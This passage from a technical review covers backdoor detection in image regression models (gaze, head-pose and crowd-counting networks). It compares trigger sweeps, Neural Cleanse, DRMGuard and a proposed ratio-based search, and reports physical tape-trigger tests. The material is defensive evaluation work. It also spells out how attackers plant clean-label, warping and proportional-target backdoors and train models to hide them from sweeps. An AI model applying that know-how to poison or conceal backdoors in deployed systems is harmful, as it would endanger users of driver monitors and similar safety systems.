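The students measured attack success differently. Van de Meene, Styslavski and Surdykowski counted an attack as successful when the output came within 5 degrees of the target. Gulyás required yaw, pitch and roll each to be within 10 degrees of straight ahead, so a head turned by 9 degrees in all three, or roughly 15 degrees in total, still counted. Mirinski (2024), in *Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks for Deep Regression Models*, divided the range of head poses into discrete classes and reported accuracy on those classes as well as the mean error. Coster and Vidican reported only mean errors.

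For example, a suspect model might miss the attacker's target by 1, 2, 3, 4, 4.5, 5.5, 6, 8, 9 and 14 degrees on ten triggered images, for a mean attack error of 5.7 degrees. On the same images, an unpoisoned reference model might miss that target by 3, 6, 8, 9, 12, 15, 18, 22, 27 and 30 degrees, for a mean of 15.

| Tolerance | Suspect model | Reference model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2° | 20% | 0% | 20 points |
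| 5° | 50% | 10% | 40 points |
| 10° | 90% | 40% | 50 points |

With a wide tolerance, images that would have landed near the target anyway count as successful attacks. In Gulyás's data, 27 per cent of the pictures already showed a head within the target range, so a 28 per cent success rate for one weakly triggered model is almost no evidence that the trigger worked. Gulyás therefore also reported a figure that counts only the images that started outside the range and moved into it when the trigger appeared. For the same model and trigger, that figure was 3.9 per cent.

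Comparing the backdoored model directly with an unpoisoned one is better still. Van de Meene ran an unpoisoned model on the warped test images, and 11.7 per cent of its predictions fell within 5 degrees of the attacker's target, against 99.2 per cent of the backdoored model's. None of the other theses gives an unpoisoned model's success rate on triggered images.

Bentsnijder plotted the share of images that fell within each tolerance, which avoids choosing a cut-off and shows partial effects that a single rate can hide. Styslavski's attempted repair had such an effect. After 128 rounds of further training on clean images, the success rate fell from 99.9 to 0.4 per cent, but the mean attack error was 43.8 degrees, compared with 58.3 for a model that had never learned its trigger. The trigger apparently still shifted the repaired model's predictions some way towards the target, and Styslavski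 also concluded that the backdoor wasn't entirely gone.

### Trigger strength and the spacing of a sweep

An evaluator doesn't know how strong the trigger was in training. Gulyás's thesis has the most useful evidence on whether that matters, because it tests each ramp-trained model at three strengths. The table gives the percentage of triggered images for which the model's prediction fell in the target range.

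| Training strength and labels | Tested at 20 | Tested at 40 | Tested at 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, true labels | 46 | 67 | 87 |
| 40, true labels | 35 | 52 | 75 |
| 70, true labels | 28 | 38 | 54 |
| 70, false labels | 36 | 80 | 100 |

The models with true labels come from a clean-label attack, in which the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already show the target pose and does not change their annotations. For the model with false labels, the attacker poisoned 5 per cent of the training images.

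Every model responded more to a stronger ramp, even one much stronger than the ramp in its training data. Gulyás concludes that the networks learn the shape of the pattern and not its intensity. But a much weaker ramp had little effect on the model with false labels. The trigger worked almost every time at the training strength of 70, but at 20 the share of pictures in range was barely above the 27 per cent that were in range without it.

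The maximum strength in a sweep therefore matters more than fine steps. Strengths of 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 should be close enough together if the response keeps growing with strength, but a sweep that stopped at 20 to keep its images looking natural would have missed a working backdoor. An attacker may also deliberately train with a faint ramp that nobody notices in the dataset and use a strong one later.

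Gulyás didn't run an unpoisoned model on the ramped images, so part of the rise at strong settings may be ordinary damage. A bright gradient could wash out the face and push any network towards an average pose. A large response at weak settings is more suspicious, because a barely visible pattern shouldn't disturb an unpoisoned model much. The evaluator still needs strong settings, because testing only weak ones could miss a backdoor.

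This evidence covers one trigger family in one thesis. The other students who varied trigger strength trained a new model for each setting and tested it only at that setting. Their tables show how faint a trigger can be and still be learned, but not how a finished model responds to a stronger or weaker version of its trigger. To set the spacing for another family, the evaluator can plant a trigger in a positive control, test versions that differ from it in small steps, and see how quickly the response fades.

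### Running the sweep

1. Collect a few hundred clean images with correct annotations, covering the full range of outputs. Obtain several reference models with the same architecture, trained on trusted data of the same kind.
2. Choose the trigger families. For a face model, the Delft work suggests patches, single pixels, stripes, ramps, smooth random patterns, noise, blur and warps.
3. Set the strengths on a doubling scale, and vary size, position, colour and frequency where the family has them.
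4. Compare altered and original images pixel by pixel to check that the software changes what it should and nothing else.
5. Run every image through the candidate and the references, once clean and once under each alteration. Use exactly the same altered files for all the models.
6. For each alteration, record the mean shift and the spread of the outputs.
7. Repeat any striking result on images that played no part in finding it.

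A sweep gains nothing from stripe frequencies above one cycle for every two pixels, because a pixel grid can't represent them and they appear as lower frequencies instead. Surdykowski tested stripes of up to 150 cycles across an image 224 pixels wide, where the limit is 112. The pattern at 150 cycles is identical to the one at 74 with light and dark swapped.

The pixel check can catch mistakes that accuracy figures would not reveal. One of Bentsnijder's blur triggers has a kernel of 3 by 3 pixels and a width parameter of 0.2. By the formula in the thesis, each adjacent pixel gets about four millionths of the weight of the centre, so the blur changes the picture by far less than one brightness level. Yet the network apparently responded to it, with an attack error of 0.33 degrees. Either the printed settings are wrong or another processing step marked the poisoned images. An evaluator who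 built a positive control this way could end up testing for a software artefact instead of the blur.

A trigger sweep rarely takes much computing time. Three patch sizes, nine positions and four colours make 108 conditions. Five families of full-image triggers, each with six strengths and three variants, add 90. Testing all 198 conditions on 500 images and four models takes 396,000 predictions, or less than seven minutes at 1,000 images a second. But the more conditions a sweep includes, the more likely an unpoisoned model is to react strongly to at least one of them by chance.

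### Reading the response

For image x and alteration T, the shift is the model's output on T(x) minus its output on x. Averaging the shifts isn't enough. For example, five faces might have clean yaw outputs of −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20 degrees, with a standard deviation of 14.1. The table shows four ways in which these outputs might change. Spread is the standard deviation of the altered outputs. Slope is the slope of the best-fit line when altered outputs are plotted against clean ones, and scatter is the typical distance from that line.

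| Response | Altered outputs | Mean shift | Spread | Slope | Scatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed output | 1, −1, 0, 1, −1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Proportional shift | −10, −5, 0, 5, 10 | 0 | 7.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Constant offset | −10, 0, 10, 20, 30 | 10 | 14.1 | 1 | 0 |
| General degradation | 5, −25, 10, −10, 20 | 0 | 15.8 | 0.45 | 14.5 |

Only the constant offset moves the mean. A backdoor that forces every gaze straight ahead, the target in Surdykowski's experiments, could leave the average yaw unchanged in a balanced set of faces, but it would show up as a collapse in spread. The proportional shift and the general degradation have nearly the same slope but differ in scatter, because the proportional shift only rescales the network's estimate for each face, while under degradation the output largely stops depending on the face.

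Severe enough alterations may also drive an unpoisoned model towards one constant output. Most of the Delft students trained their networks to minimise absolute error, and when such a network can extract no information from an image, its best answer is the median of its training data. The evaluator should therefore check which value the outputs collapse to. Vidican's target was an upward gaze that no picture in the dataset showed, so an unpoisoned network would not settle there just because it couldn't interpret the image. A collapse to straight ahead is more ambiguous, and interpreting it requires a comparison with reference models.

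None of the theses tests the proportional case. Styslavski's formal definition of a backdoor allows the attacker to apply any function to the model's normal output, but the experiment used a constant, as did the others. For a crowd counter, the equivalent analysis would plot triggered counts against clean counts and look for a line through zero with a slope such as 0.2. Rain and other weather can also change the slope in unpoisoned counters, so the slope, like the mean, must be compared with a reference.

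### Triggers that a sweep misses

A sweep finds only triggers close to the ones it tries, and some families contain a very large number of possible triggers. A single-pixel trigger like Coster's green one could be any colour and in any of 10,000 positions in a 100 by 100 pixel image. A sweep over nine positions would almost certainly miss it unless the network also reacted to similar pixels elsewhere, which Coster didn't test.

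Warping triggers are even harder to search for. Styslavski's trigger uses a grid of 12 by 12 control points, each with a random horizontal and vertical displacement, so 288 numbers define it. That is too many to guess, but a sweep may not need the exact warp. When Styslavski trained a model on only clean and poisoned images, other random warps also set off the backdoor in 44 per cent of test images. The network had learned to respond to the general traces of warping, so a sweep with a handful of random warps would have exposed the backdoor.

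In the published warping attack, the attacker also warps some training images with other random fields and leaves their annotations correct, which teaches the network to ignore every warp except the trigger. Styslavski did this with 20 per cent of the training images. The response to other warps dropped to 0.12 per cent, while the true trigger still worked on 99.8 per cent. Van de Meene's attack included the same step. A sweep would find almost nothing in such a model, and stronger warps would probably not help because their shape would still be wrong.

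How strongly a negative sweep counts against a backdoor therefore depends on how the attacker trained the model, which the evaluator doesn't know. A negative sweep is fairly good evidence against careless backdoors and against families with a broad response, such as ramps. Positive controls should include models that the evaluator has trained to ignore near misses, because otherwise the sweep will look more sensitive than it is.

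### Strong responses in unpoisoned models

A sweep can also come up positive on a model that nobody tampered with, because normally trained networks can have weaknesses that behave just like backdoors. A classifier that has mostly seen one species of bird at red feeders might name that bird whenever a red patch appears. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched for such weaknesses in 56 classifiers downloaded from the internet, using 20 published backdoor attacks as a guide. They found 315, and most of the published attacks had a natural counterpart. There appears to be no similar count for regression models, but the mechanism is not specific to classification. A gaze dataset in which people squint into a lamp on the left could teach a network that a bright left edge means looking left.

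Tao and colleagues regard these weaknesses as just as dangerous as planted ones, since an attacker can exploit either. That seems right for a release decision. If a faint stripe pattern reliably makes a driver monitor report that the driver is watching the road, the developer should fix the weakness whether or not someone planted it.

The remedy still depends on whether the weakness was planted or natural. A planted backdoor is a reason to discard the model, find out who had access to the data or weights, and retrain from trusted sources. A natural weakness would probably return after retraining on the same untampered data, so the better fix is to add correctly annotated images that contain the pattern, much as rainy training images with true counts steadied the crowd counters.

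Reference models are the main way to tell a backdoor from an ordinary sensitivity to the stripes. If they react as strongly as the candidate does, the cause is probably the architecture or the kind of data they share. That inference fails if the references were trained on the same poisoned public dataset as the candidate, because they would then have the same backdoor. If only the candidate reacts, poisoning becomes more likely, but an unpoisoned model can also develop a sensitivity that the others lack. With five references and an unpoisoned candidate trained in the same way, the candidate has a one-in-six chance of showing the largest response to any given alteration, so ranking first is weak evidence by itself. It is much harder to explain without a backdoor why a candidate's predictions would all shift to one unusual angle while those of all five references move by only a degree or two.

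## Reconstructing an unknown trigger with DRMGuard

Trigger reconstruction, unlike a trigger sweep, doesn't require guessing the trigger. A program uses the model's gradients to alter clean images in small steps until it reaches the smallest alteration that produces backdoor-like behaviour. The search needs a formula that defines such behaviour. For image regression, the main published formula comes from DRMGuard, a 2024 method that Du and colleagues built for gaze and head-pose models.

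### How Neural Cleanse searches a classifier

DRMGuard adapts an idea from classifiers. In 2019, Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, proposed searching for a trigger one label at a time. To test the label "stop sign", the program looks for a pattern Δ and a mask m that make the model label every clean image a stop sign. The altered image is

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ,

so the pattern replaces a pixel where the mask is 1 and leaves it alone where the mask is 0. The program minimises

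ℓ(target label, f(x′)) + λ·|m|,

where ℓ is the classification error and |m| is the total size of the mask. During the search it adjusts the weight λ so that more than 99 per cent of the clean images receive the target label. Then it does the same for every other label.

A backdoor is a shortcut to one label, so the mask for that label should be unusually small. Suppose five labels need masks of 12, 80, 90, 100 and 110 pixels. The median is 90, and the median distance from it is 10. Neural Cleanse multiplies that distance by 1.4826, a standard correction, and divides each label's own distance from the median by the result. The 12-pixel mask scores 5.3. Neural Cleanse treats a label as backdoored if its mask is smaller than the median and its score is above 2.

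All six backdoored classifiers in the original experiments scored above 3, and their clean counterparts scored below 2. The reconstructed triggers didn't always look like the planted ones. In one face-recognition model, the planted square had a mask size of 3,481, while the program found a trigger of size 311 in a different part of the image. A reconstruction therefore may not show the attacker's trigger, and a mismatch doesn't mean the method failed.

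The method is much weaker outside the conditions it was designed for. In *BEAGLE*, Cheng, Tao and colleagues (2023) tested it on sets of 20 backdoored and 20 clean classifiers. It sorted 88 per cent correctly when the trigger was a patch that worked on every image, but only 65 per cent for warping triggers and 45 per cent for one photo filter. Guessing would get 50 per cent. The method can also find a trigger that nobody planted. In an example from *Pick your Poison* (2023), the reconstructed trigger for the class "airplane" resembled an airplane, which a classifier should label "airplane" anyway.

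### Losing the list of labels

A gaze model has no set of labels to test one by one. Du and colleagues call it infeasible to enumerate every possible target, which seems too strong for a model with two outputs. If yaw and pitch each run from −40 to 40 degrees, a grid with 5-degree spacing has 17 × 17 = 289 targets. Neural Cleanse took 14.6 seconds per label on one face-recognition model, and at that speed the grid would take a little over an hour. Du and colleagues are clearly right about density maps, because a map of only 1,000 cells with ten possible values in each has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible targets.

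Losing the comparison between labels is more serious. With a classifier for 43 traffic signs, a tester can compare a suspicious label against the 42 others in the same model. Neighbouring angles in a gaze model can't serve as controls, because a trigger that makes the model predict 10 degrees for every image also almost works for a target of 12 degrees. A regression test therefore has to judge the size of the reconstructed change against a fixed threshold or reference models.

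### An earlier defence for small inputs

In *Backdoor Attack and Defense for Deep Regression*, Li, Kesidis and colleagues (2021) worked around the missing list by checking the model against correct answers. Their network estimates the price of a financial option from five numbers, including volatility and the interest rate. A slower numerical solver can compute the correct price for any input.

The planted backdoor multiplies the price by 1.5 when the inputs fall inside a small region. The training data combined 200,000 correct examples with 2,000 false ones inside the region and 8,000 correct ones around its edge. The trained network priced 96.5 per cent of test inputs from the region at between 1.4 and 1.6 times their true value. Its mean squared error on ordinary inputs rose by less than 3 per cent.

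To find the backdoor, the program starts from training examples and moves towards inputs where the network's output differs most from the solver's. Large errors are normal far from any training data, but suspicious when surrounded by training examples, because the network had plenty of data there from which to learn the right answer. The search produced 15,847 separate error peaks. Only six had more than 500 training examples close by, and all six lay in or beside the backdoor region.

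The search found this proportional target because comparing an output with the right answer works for any kind of false output. Images are harder because no solver can count the people in an arbitrary picture, and the search needs the training data to tell suspicious errors from normal ones. A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels also has 150,528 input values instead of five, so a measure of closeness that works for option prices may have little meaning for images.

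### The terms of DRMGuard

Du and colleagues replaced the list of targets with a search for the collapse in outputs that a fixed target causes. DRMGuard trains a small generator network that turns each clean image x into an altered image x′, and it minimises

λ₁ · (average variance of the outputs on x′) + (average of ‖x′ − x‖₁) + λ₂ · r.

**Output variance.** For a model with several outputs, the program computes the variance of each one across the images and averages the results. The five faces in the sweep example, with clean yaws from −20 to 20 degrees, have a variance of 200. If an alteration changes the outputs to 9, 10, 11, 10 and 10, the variance falls to 0.4. The program doesn't need to know that the attacker chose 10 degrees, and the mean of the altered outputs gives an estimate of the target. In the published plots this estimate settled close to the output that the real trigger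 produced. (*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) describes an earlier classifier method, STS, that also looked for a trigger that makes all outputs similar.)

The term ‖x′ − x‖₁ measures the size of the input change by summing the absolute changes to all the pixel values. Without this term, the generator could replace every face with the same grey rectangle, and any model would then give a constant output. The generator is a network, so the change it produces can differ from image to image. Neural Cleanse's single mask and pattern can't represent a warp, which moves different edges in different faces.

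**Feature angles.** The last layer of these models computes each output from a list of internal numbers, the feature vector h, as

y = ‖w‖ · ‖h‖ · cos α + b.

Here w holds the layer's weights, b is a constant, and α is the angle between w and h. An output can stay constant across images if the length of h and the angle both stay constant, or if the angle stays close to 90 degrees, where the length hardly matters. For example, if w has length 1 and b is zero, feature vectors of length 8, 10 and 12 give outputs of 4, 5 and 6 at an angle of 60 degrees, but all give zero at 90 degrees.

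Du and colleagues compared the angles on clean and triggered images for four attacks on two datasets. In all eight cases, the variance of the angles on triggered images was between 0.02 and 8 per cent of its clean value. The variance of the lengths showed no such pattern, and in one case it was 2.6 times its clean value. The term r is the same ratio of angle variances, computed on the generator's images, so minimising it steers the search towards alterations that reduce the variance of the angles, as real triggers did.

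**Attention weighting.** These terms still leave an easy way out. A gaze model depends on the eyes, and blurring them slightly may be enough to make its outputs agree, whether or not it has a backdoor. In one model whose trigger was a red square in the bottom right corner, an unweighted search altered the eyes and missed the corner. DRMGuard therefore computes from the gradients how strongly each pixel affects the output and scales the result to a weight T between 0 and 1. The image that enters the model is

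x′ = G(x)·(1 − T) + x·T,

where G(x) is the generator's proposal. A pixel with a weight of 0.9 takes on only a tenth of the proposed change, while one with a weight of 0.1 takes on nine-tenths.

None of these terms uses the correct annotations, so the evaluator can run the search on clean images without them. The evaluator needs the true angles or counts only to measure ordinary error and to repair the model afterwards. This could matter for crowd counters, where annotating one picture can mean marking hundreds of heads.

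### The 3 per cent threshold

After the search, DRMGuard flags the model if the average change is less than 3 per cent of the largest total pixel value in any clean image. Suppose the images are 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, with values from 0 to 1, and the brightest has an average value of 0.6. Its total is about 90,300, so the threshold is about 2,710. A red patch of 20 by 20 pixels, the size that Du and colleagues planted, changes the total by at most 1,200, which is well below the threshold.

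Even a faint overlay can reach the threshold, because a total change of 2,710 spread over the whole image averages 0.018 per value, or 4.6 brightness levels out of 255. If DRMGuard faithfully reconstructed a stronger overlay, the change would exceed the threshold and the model would pass. However, Du and colleagues also tested two full-image triggers, Blend and SIG, and DRMGuard flagged all ten models with each trigger. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, describe Blend as mixing a fixed pattern into the picture and SIG as adding a sinusoidal signal. The DRMGuard paper doesn't state how strong the overlays were, so they may have been faint. Alternatively, the search may have found a smaller change that set off the same backdoor, as Neural Cleanse did with the square.

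The threshold for the whole set depends on its brightest image. Adding one image with an average value of 0.9 would raise the threshold by half and might turn a passing model into a failing one. An evaluator should fix the image set before the search, or use the average of the images' totals instead of the maximum.

A more basic gap is that the rule doesn't test whether the reconstructed trigger works. When Du and colleagues removed the feature-angle term, the generator could no longer make the outputs agree. It shrank the change towards nothing instead, so the rule flagged all twenty models, both clean and backdoored. Neural Cleanse guards against this by requiring a success rate above 99 per cent before it compares masks. A regression test could similarly require, for instance, that the change reduce the variance of the outputs on fresh images to less than 5 per cent of its clean value.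 If the search can't meet that threshold, the result is inconclusive, however small the change.

### Detection results

Du and colleagues trained ten backdoored and ten clean models for most of their tests. They used ResNet-18 except where the table lists another architecture.

| Dataset and trigger | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPIIFaceGaze, each of four main attacks | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 95% |
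| MPIIFaceGaze, Blend | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 95% |
| MPIIFaceGaze, SIG | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 95% |
| MPIIFaceGaze, two warps with different targets | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 95% |
| ColumbiaGaze, warp | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 70% |
| Biwi Kinect, warp | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 100% |
| Pandora, warp | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 85% |
| MPIIFaceGaze, warp, ResNet-34 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 100% |
| MPIIFaceGaze, warp, MobileNetV1 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 85% |
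| MPIIFaceGaze, warp, larger set | 29 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 90% |

The four main attacks were a red patch with false annotations, the same patch added only to faces already looking close to the target, an image warp, and a trigger that a second network generates for each image. DRMGuard detected every ResNet-18 model backdoored by any of these attacks in the ten-model tests on MPIIFaceGaze. This is good evidence that one search can handle quite different triggers when the target is fixed.

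The false-alarm results rest on less evidence than the table implies. All seven ten-model tests of ResNet-18 on MPIIFaceGaze have exactly one false alarm, and the published figures suggest that the tests of at least the four main attacks used the same ten clean models. If so, one clean model would account for every false alarm in those four tests. In the larger set, five of 30 clean models (17 per cent) were wrongly flagged, but samples of 10 or 30 models give only a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate.

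ColumbiaGaze did worst, and the amount of clean data may be part of the reason. It has 105 pictures of each of 56 people, so a tenth of it gives the search only 588 images, compared with 4,500 for MPIIFaceGaze. On MPIIFaceGaze, false alarms rose from none to two when the share of data fell from 15 to 5 per cent. Du and colleagues explain that a small alteration that works on every image is easier to find when there are fewer images, even in a clean model.

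The clean images in the experiments also come from the same random split as the training data, so the same people appear in both. An outside evaluator would probably have images of different people, taken with a different camera. The experiments don't show how much these differences would change the reconstructed triggers.

### Comparison with adapted classifier methods

Du and colleagues compared DRMGuard with Neural Cleanse and with FeatureRE, a later method for classifiers. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) introduced FeatureRE, which searches for a small group of internal neurons that fixes the predicted label regardless of the values of the other neurons. It detected backdoored classifiers with 93 per cent accuracy on average.

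The comparison uses the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model needs a smaller reconstructed change than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Attack on MPIIFaceGaze | Adapted Neural Cleanse | Adapted FeatureRE | DRMGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.270 | 0.730 | 1.000 |
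| Image-specific trigger | 0.300 | 0.560 | 1.000 |
| Warp | 0.940 | 0.560 | 1.000 |
| Patch on near-target faces | 0.005 | 0.545 | 1.000 |
| All attacks | 0.379 | 0.599 | 1.000 |

An AUC of 1.000 is compatible with one false alarm in ten because the ranking can be perfect while the threshold is in the wrong place. If the backdoored models needed changes of 1 to 2 per cent and the clean ones needed 2.8 per cent or more, any threshold between 2 and 2.8 per cent would separate them, but a threshold of 3 per cent would flag a clean model. The AUC shows that a good threshold existed for these twenty models, but an evaluator with one unfamiliar model has to choose the threshold beforehand.

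Neural Cleanse did worse than chance on three of the four attacks. For the patch on near-target faces, the clean models nearly always needed a smaller change than the backdoored ones. Reversing the rule wouldn't help, because that would ruin the good result on warps.

The continuous output alone probably doesn't explain this failure. To adapt the classifier methods, Du and colleagues optimized the target along with the trigger. The error left after fitting the best single target to a set of outputs measures their spread. With squared error it is the variance, and with the absolute error used here it is the average distance from the median. Adapted Neural Cleanse was therefore minimizing nearly the same quantity as DRMGuard's variance term. It could also represent a fixed patch exactly, yet its AUC for the patch was 0.270.

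Most of DRMGuard's advantage must then come from its other parts. Du and colleagues' ablation tests, which removed one part at a time, support this. Without the attention weighting, the search found small changes around the eyes in clean models, and DRMGuard flagged all ten clean models as backdoored. It also flagged all ten without the feature-angle term. Accuracy fell to 50 per cent in both cases.

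FeatureRE failed because a regression model adds up the contributions of all its neurons. A classifier chooses the label with the highest score, so a few neurons can determine the label by raising one score enough. In a regression model, if a trigger makes a few neurons contribute an extra 10 degrees, every estimate shifts by 10 degrees, but the estimates still differ from face to face. To hold the output at one value, the trigger has to control the total. Du and colleagues found that the adapted FeatureRE couldn't produce an alteration that made the outputs agree.

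### Sensitivity to the settings

DRMGuard's result depends on weights that the evaluator must choose. When Du and colleagues varied one setting at a time on MPIIFaceGaze with warping triggers, DRMGuard detected all ten backdoored models every time, and only the number of false alarms changed.

| Setting | Values tried | Clean models flagged, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on output variance, λ₁ | 10, 20, 30 | 0, 1, 1 |
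| Weight on feature angles, λ₂ | 600, 800, 1,000 | 5, 1, 0 |
| Clean images, as a share of the dataset | 5%, 10%, 15% | 2, 1, 0 |

Lowering λ₂ from 800 to 600 raised the false alarms from one in ten to five in ten. For head pose, Du and colleagues used a λ₂ of only 100. A value that works for one task could therefore make the test useless on another, and nobody has published a value for counting. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) lists the need for careful tuning and computing power as general limitations of trigger reconstruction. DRMGuard itself needs fairly little computation, about 16 minutes of optimisation per model on one graphics processor.

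Tuning is difficult partly because the variance depends on the output's units. The five yaw angles in the earlier example have a variance of 200 in squared degrees but only 0.06 in squared radians, so the same λ₁ would have a very different effect. Crowd counts can have variances in the thousands. Dividing the variance of the altered outputs by the variance of the clean outputs would remove the units, as the feature-angle term already does. The evaluator would still have to tune the weights on positive controls and reference models, then keep them fixed when testing the candidate.

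An attacker who knows about DRMGuard can try to train a model to evade it. Du and colleagues report one such attempt, in which detection accuracy stayed at 95 per cent and the backdoor became less precise.

A reconstructed trigger can also help repair a backdoored model. Du and colleagues added it to clean images, kept the correct annotations and trained the model further. In a model with a warping backdoor, this reduced the error on triggered images from 15.90 to 3.29 degrees. Further training on clean images alone reduced it to 4.32 degrees, so a developer with several thousand trusted images gets most of the benefit without the reconstructed trigger.

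Du and colleagues kept the search without a list of targets in SecureGaze, their later method for gaze models.

### Why proportional targets are different

Every backdoor in the DRMGuard experiments had a fixed target, or two fixed targets for the double warp. A backdoor in a counting model may instead have a target proportional to the true count. If a model correctly counts three scenes with 50, 100 and 150 people, the variance of its outputs is (50² + 0² + 50²)/3, or about 1,667. The table shows how different triggers would change that variance.

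| Effect of the trigger | Altered counts | Variance, compared with clean | Altered count ÷ clean count |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50, 100, 150 | 100% | 1, 1, 1 |
| Fixed target of 40 | 40, 40, 40 | 0% | 0.8, 0.4, 0.27 |
| Target ratio of 0.2 | 10, 20, 30 | 4% | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Target ratio of 2 | 100, 200, 300 | 400% | 2, 2, 2 |
| 40 people removed | 10, 60, 110 | 100% | 0.2, 0.6, 0.73 |

Multiplying every count by k multiplies the variance by k², so DRMGuard might find a backdoor with a target ratio of 0.2. The backdoored CSRNet counter, whose triggered ratio is 0.24, would keep about 6 per cent of the variance. A ratio of 0.8 would leave 64 per cent, and the search would probably settle on some other alteration that disrupts the model's counts more.

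With a ratio of 2, the real trigger raises the variance, so the optimisation would move away from it. The same is true of any backdoor that inflates the count, so looking for low variance is the wrong way to find a backdoor that makes a counter report a crowd where there is none.

The feature-angle term has the same built-in assumption. If b is zero, a network can cut its output to a fifth by shortening every feature vector to a fifth of its length. The angles don't change at all, so r stays at 1, and the search gets no credit for finding the trigger. (A density-map counter also computes each cell from its own feature vector, so the term would need redefining before anyone could apply it.)

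The images need a wide range of counts for either kind of target to stand out, so choosing scenes with similar counts wouldn't solve the problem. If every scene holds about 100 people, a trigger with a ratio of 2 makes all the outputs about 200, but the outputs are already similar without a trigger, at about 100.

### A search based on ratios

The last column of the table suggests a different objective. Let c(x) be the model's count for a clean image and c(x′) its count for the altered version. Their ratio, R = c(x′)/c(x), is constant under a proportional target, so the obvious step is to minimise the variance of R instead of that of the count.

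That fails immediately. An unaltered image has a ratio of 1, so leaving every image alone gives zero variance and zero input change, which is the best possible score. DRMGuard doesn't have this problem because the clean outputs vary. A ratio search has to specify a change in the count, for example by choosing a target ratio k and minimising

λ · (average of (R/k − 1)²) + (average of ‖x′ − x‖₁).

For k = 0.2, an unaltered image contributes (1/0.2 − 1)² = 16 to the average, while an image at a ratio of 0.24 contributes 0.04. The evaluator can run the search for k = 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2, 1.5, 2 and 3. These values form a list similar to Neural Cleanse's, which is possible because a proportional target is a single number even when the output is a map with thousands of cells. At DRMGuard's speed, the eight searches would take a little over two hours per model, though crowd images are larger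 and would take longer.

No published study appears to have tested this objective. It is derived from the definition of a proportional target and could fail in several ways.

The generator could lower a clean counter's output by painting over people. In a picture of 1,000 by 800 pixels with 100 heads of 15 by 15 pixels each, hiding 80 heads alters 18,000 pixels, or 2.25 per cent of the image. A clean counter would then report a fifth of the original crowd, even though the change is below DRMGuard's 3 per cent threshold. To prevent this, the evaluator can restrict the search to one overlay for all images, since a single overlay can't cover heads that are in different places in every scene. However, the search would then probably miss warps and other triggers that change with the image.

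Attention weighting would also make the generator less likely to erase heads, but it could make the real trigger harder to find. If rain and snow overlays work by interfering with the heads, as Sun and colleagues suggest, a weighting that protects the heads might suppress the pixels the trigger depends on. The only way to find out is to test the method on positive controls with and without the weighting.

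Searching for ratios close to 1 will produce false alarms. An unpoisoned CSRNet already counted 1.25 times the true crowd in rain, so a search for k = 1.2 could succeed on a clean model by producing a pattern that resembles rain. Searching for a reduction to a fifth is more promising, because none of the unpoisoned counters in those experiments fell below a ratio of 0.77. The search also needs a minimum clean count of perhaps 20 people, because one extra person doubles the count in a scene that holds only one.

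The search would still miss a trigger that removes a fixed number of people, as in one of Luo's attacks. Such a trigger keeps the difference c(x′) − c(x) constant while the ratio varies, so finding it requires a separate search over a list of differences. An evaluator needs all three objectives to cover fixed, proportional and constant-difference targets, and each objective adds chances for a clean model to look suspicious.

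The evaluator should set the threshold from reference models rather than use DRMGuard's 3 per cent. For each k, the evaluator runs the same search on the references and the candidate, discards any search that didn't reach the target ratio on fresh images, and compares the sizes of the changes. If five references need changes of 6 to 9 per cent to reach k = 0.2 and the candidate needs only 1 per cent, the evaluator should examine the candidate closely. Before relying on this comparison, the evaluator should test it on positive controls with planted target ratios of 0.2 and 2.

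## Physical triggers and the SecureGaze tests

In the tests described so far, software added the trigger to an image file. Someone attacking an installed system usually can't edit those files, so they have to put an object in front of the camera, such as a sticker, a shirt or a traffic cone. The object must still work as a trigger after the camera has captured and compressed the image. *FIGhost* (2025), a paper on traffic-sign recognition, describes early digital attacks as hard to use in the physical world and highly vulnerable to environmental conditions.

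The main evidence on gaze models comes from the SecureGaze paper, in which Du and colleagues ran a large scanner test on digital triggers and a small experiment with a real object.

### White tape on a face

The physical trigger was a piece of white paper tape stuck to the face. For the training data, Du and colleagues digitally pasted white squares onto faces from GazeCapture, a set of 2.5 million phone-camera pictures of more than 1,450 people, and used straight ahead as the target gaze direction. Four volunteers then sat at a 24-inch monitor, with and without real tape on their faces, and followed a red square that appeared for two seconds in each corner. A webcam recorded their faces at 25 frames per second.

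The table gives the attack error in degrees. The red square was always in a corner, so a model that works properly should have a large attack error.

| Condition | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tape | 17.1 | 18.9 | 11.2 | 9.77 |
| Tape | 1.71 | 1.07 | 0.98 | 1.17 |
| Tape, after repair | 15.9 | 16.6 | 10.3 | 7.6 |

Real tape therefore activated a backdoor that the model had learned entirely from pasted squares. The paper gives no results for an unpoisoned model on the same taped faces. Tape by itself could shift any gaze model's predictions towards an average direction, though probably not to within two degrees of the target for all four people.

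The test also covers only four people at one desk. One circuit of the screen gives 200 frames, but consecutive frames are nearly identical, so the extra frames add little evidence. If the tape worked on only half of all faces, it would still work on all four randomly chosen volunteers one time in 16. The paper does not report tests with different lighting, distances or tape sizes.

Du and colleagues then repaired the model by training it further with the reconstructed trigger, as they had with DRMGuard. The predictions for taped faces again formed four clusters, one for each corner. But all four attack errors remained below their no-tape values, most clearly for the fourth person. The tape may still have pulled the predictions slightly towards the target, or the extra training may have changed the model's predictions regardless of tape. Testing the repaired model on the volunteers without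 tape would have distinguished between these explanations.

Repair also worked on digital triggers, cutting the error on triggered images from 9.6–20 degrees to 2.5–4.1 degrees across five attacks on two datasets.

### Activating a backdoor and finding one

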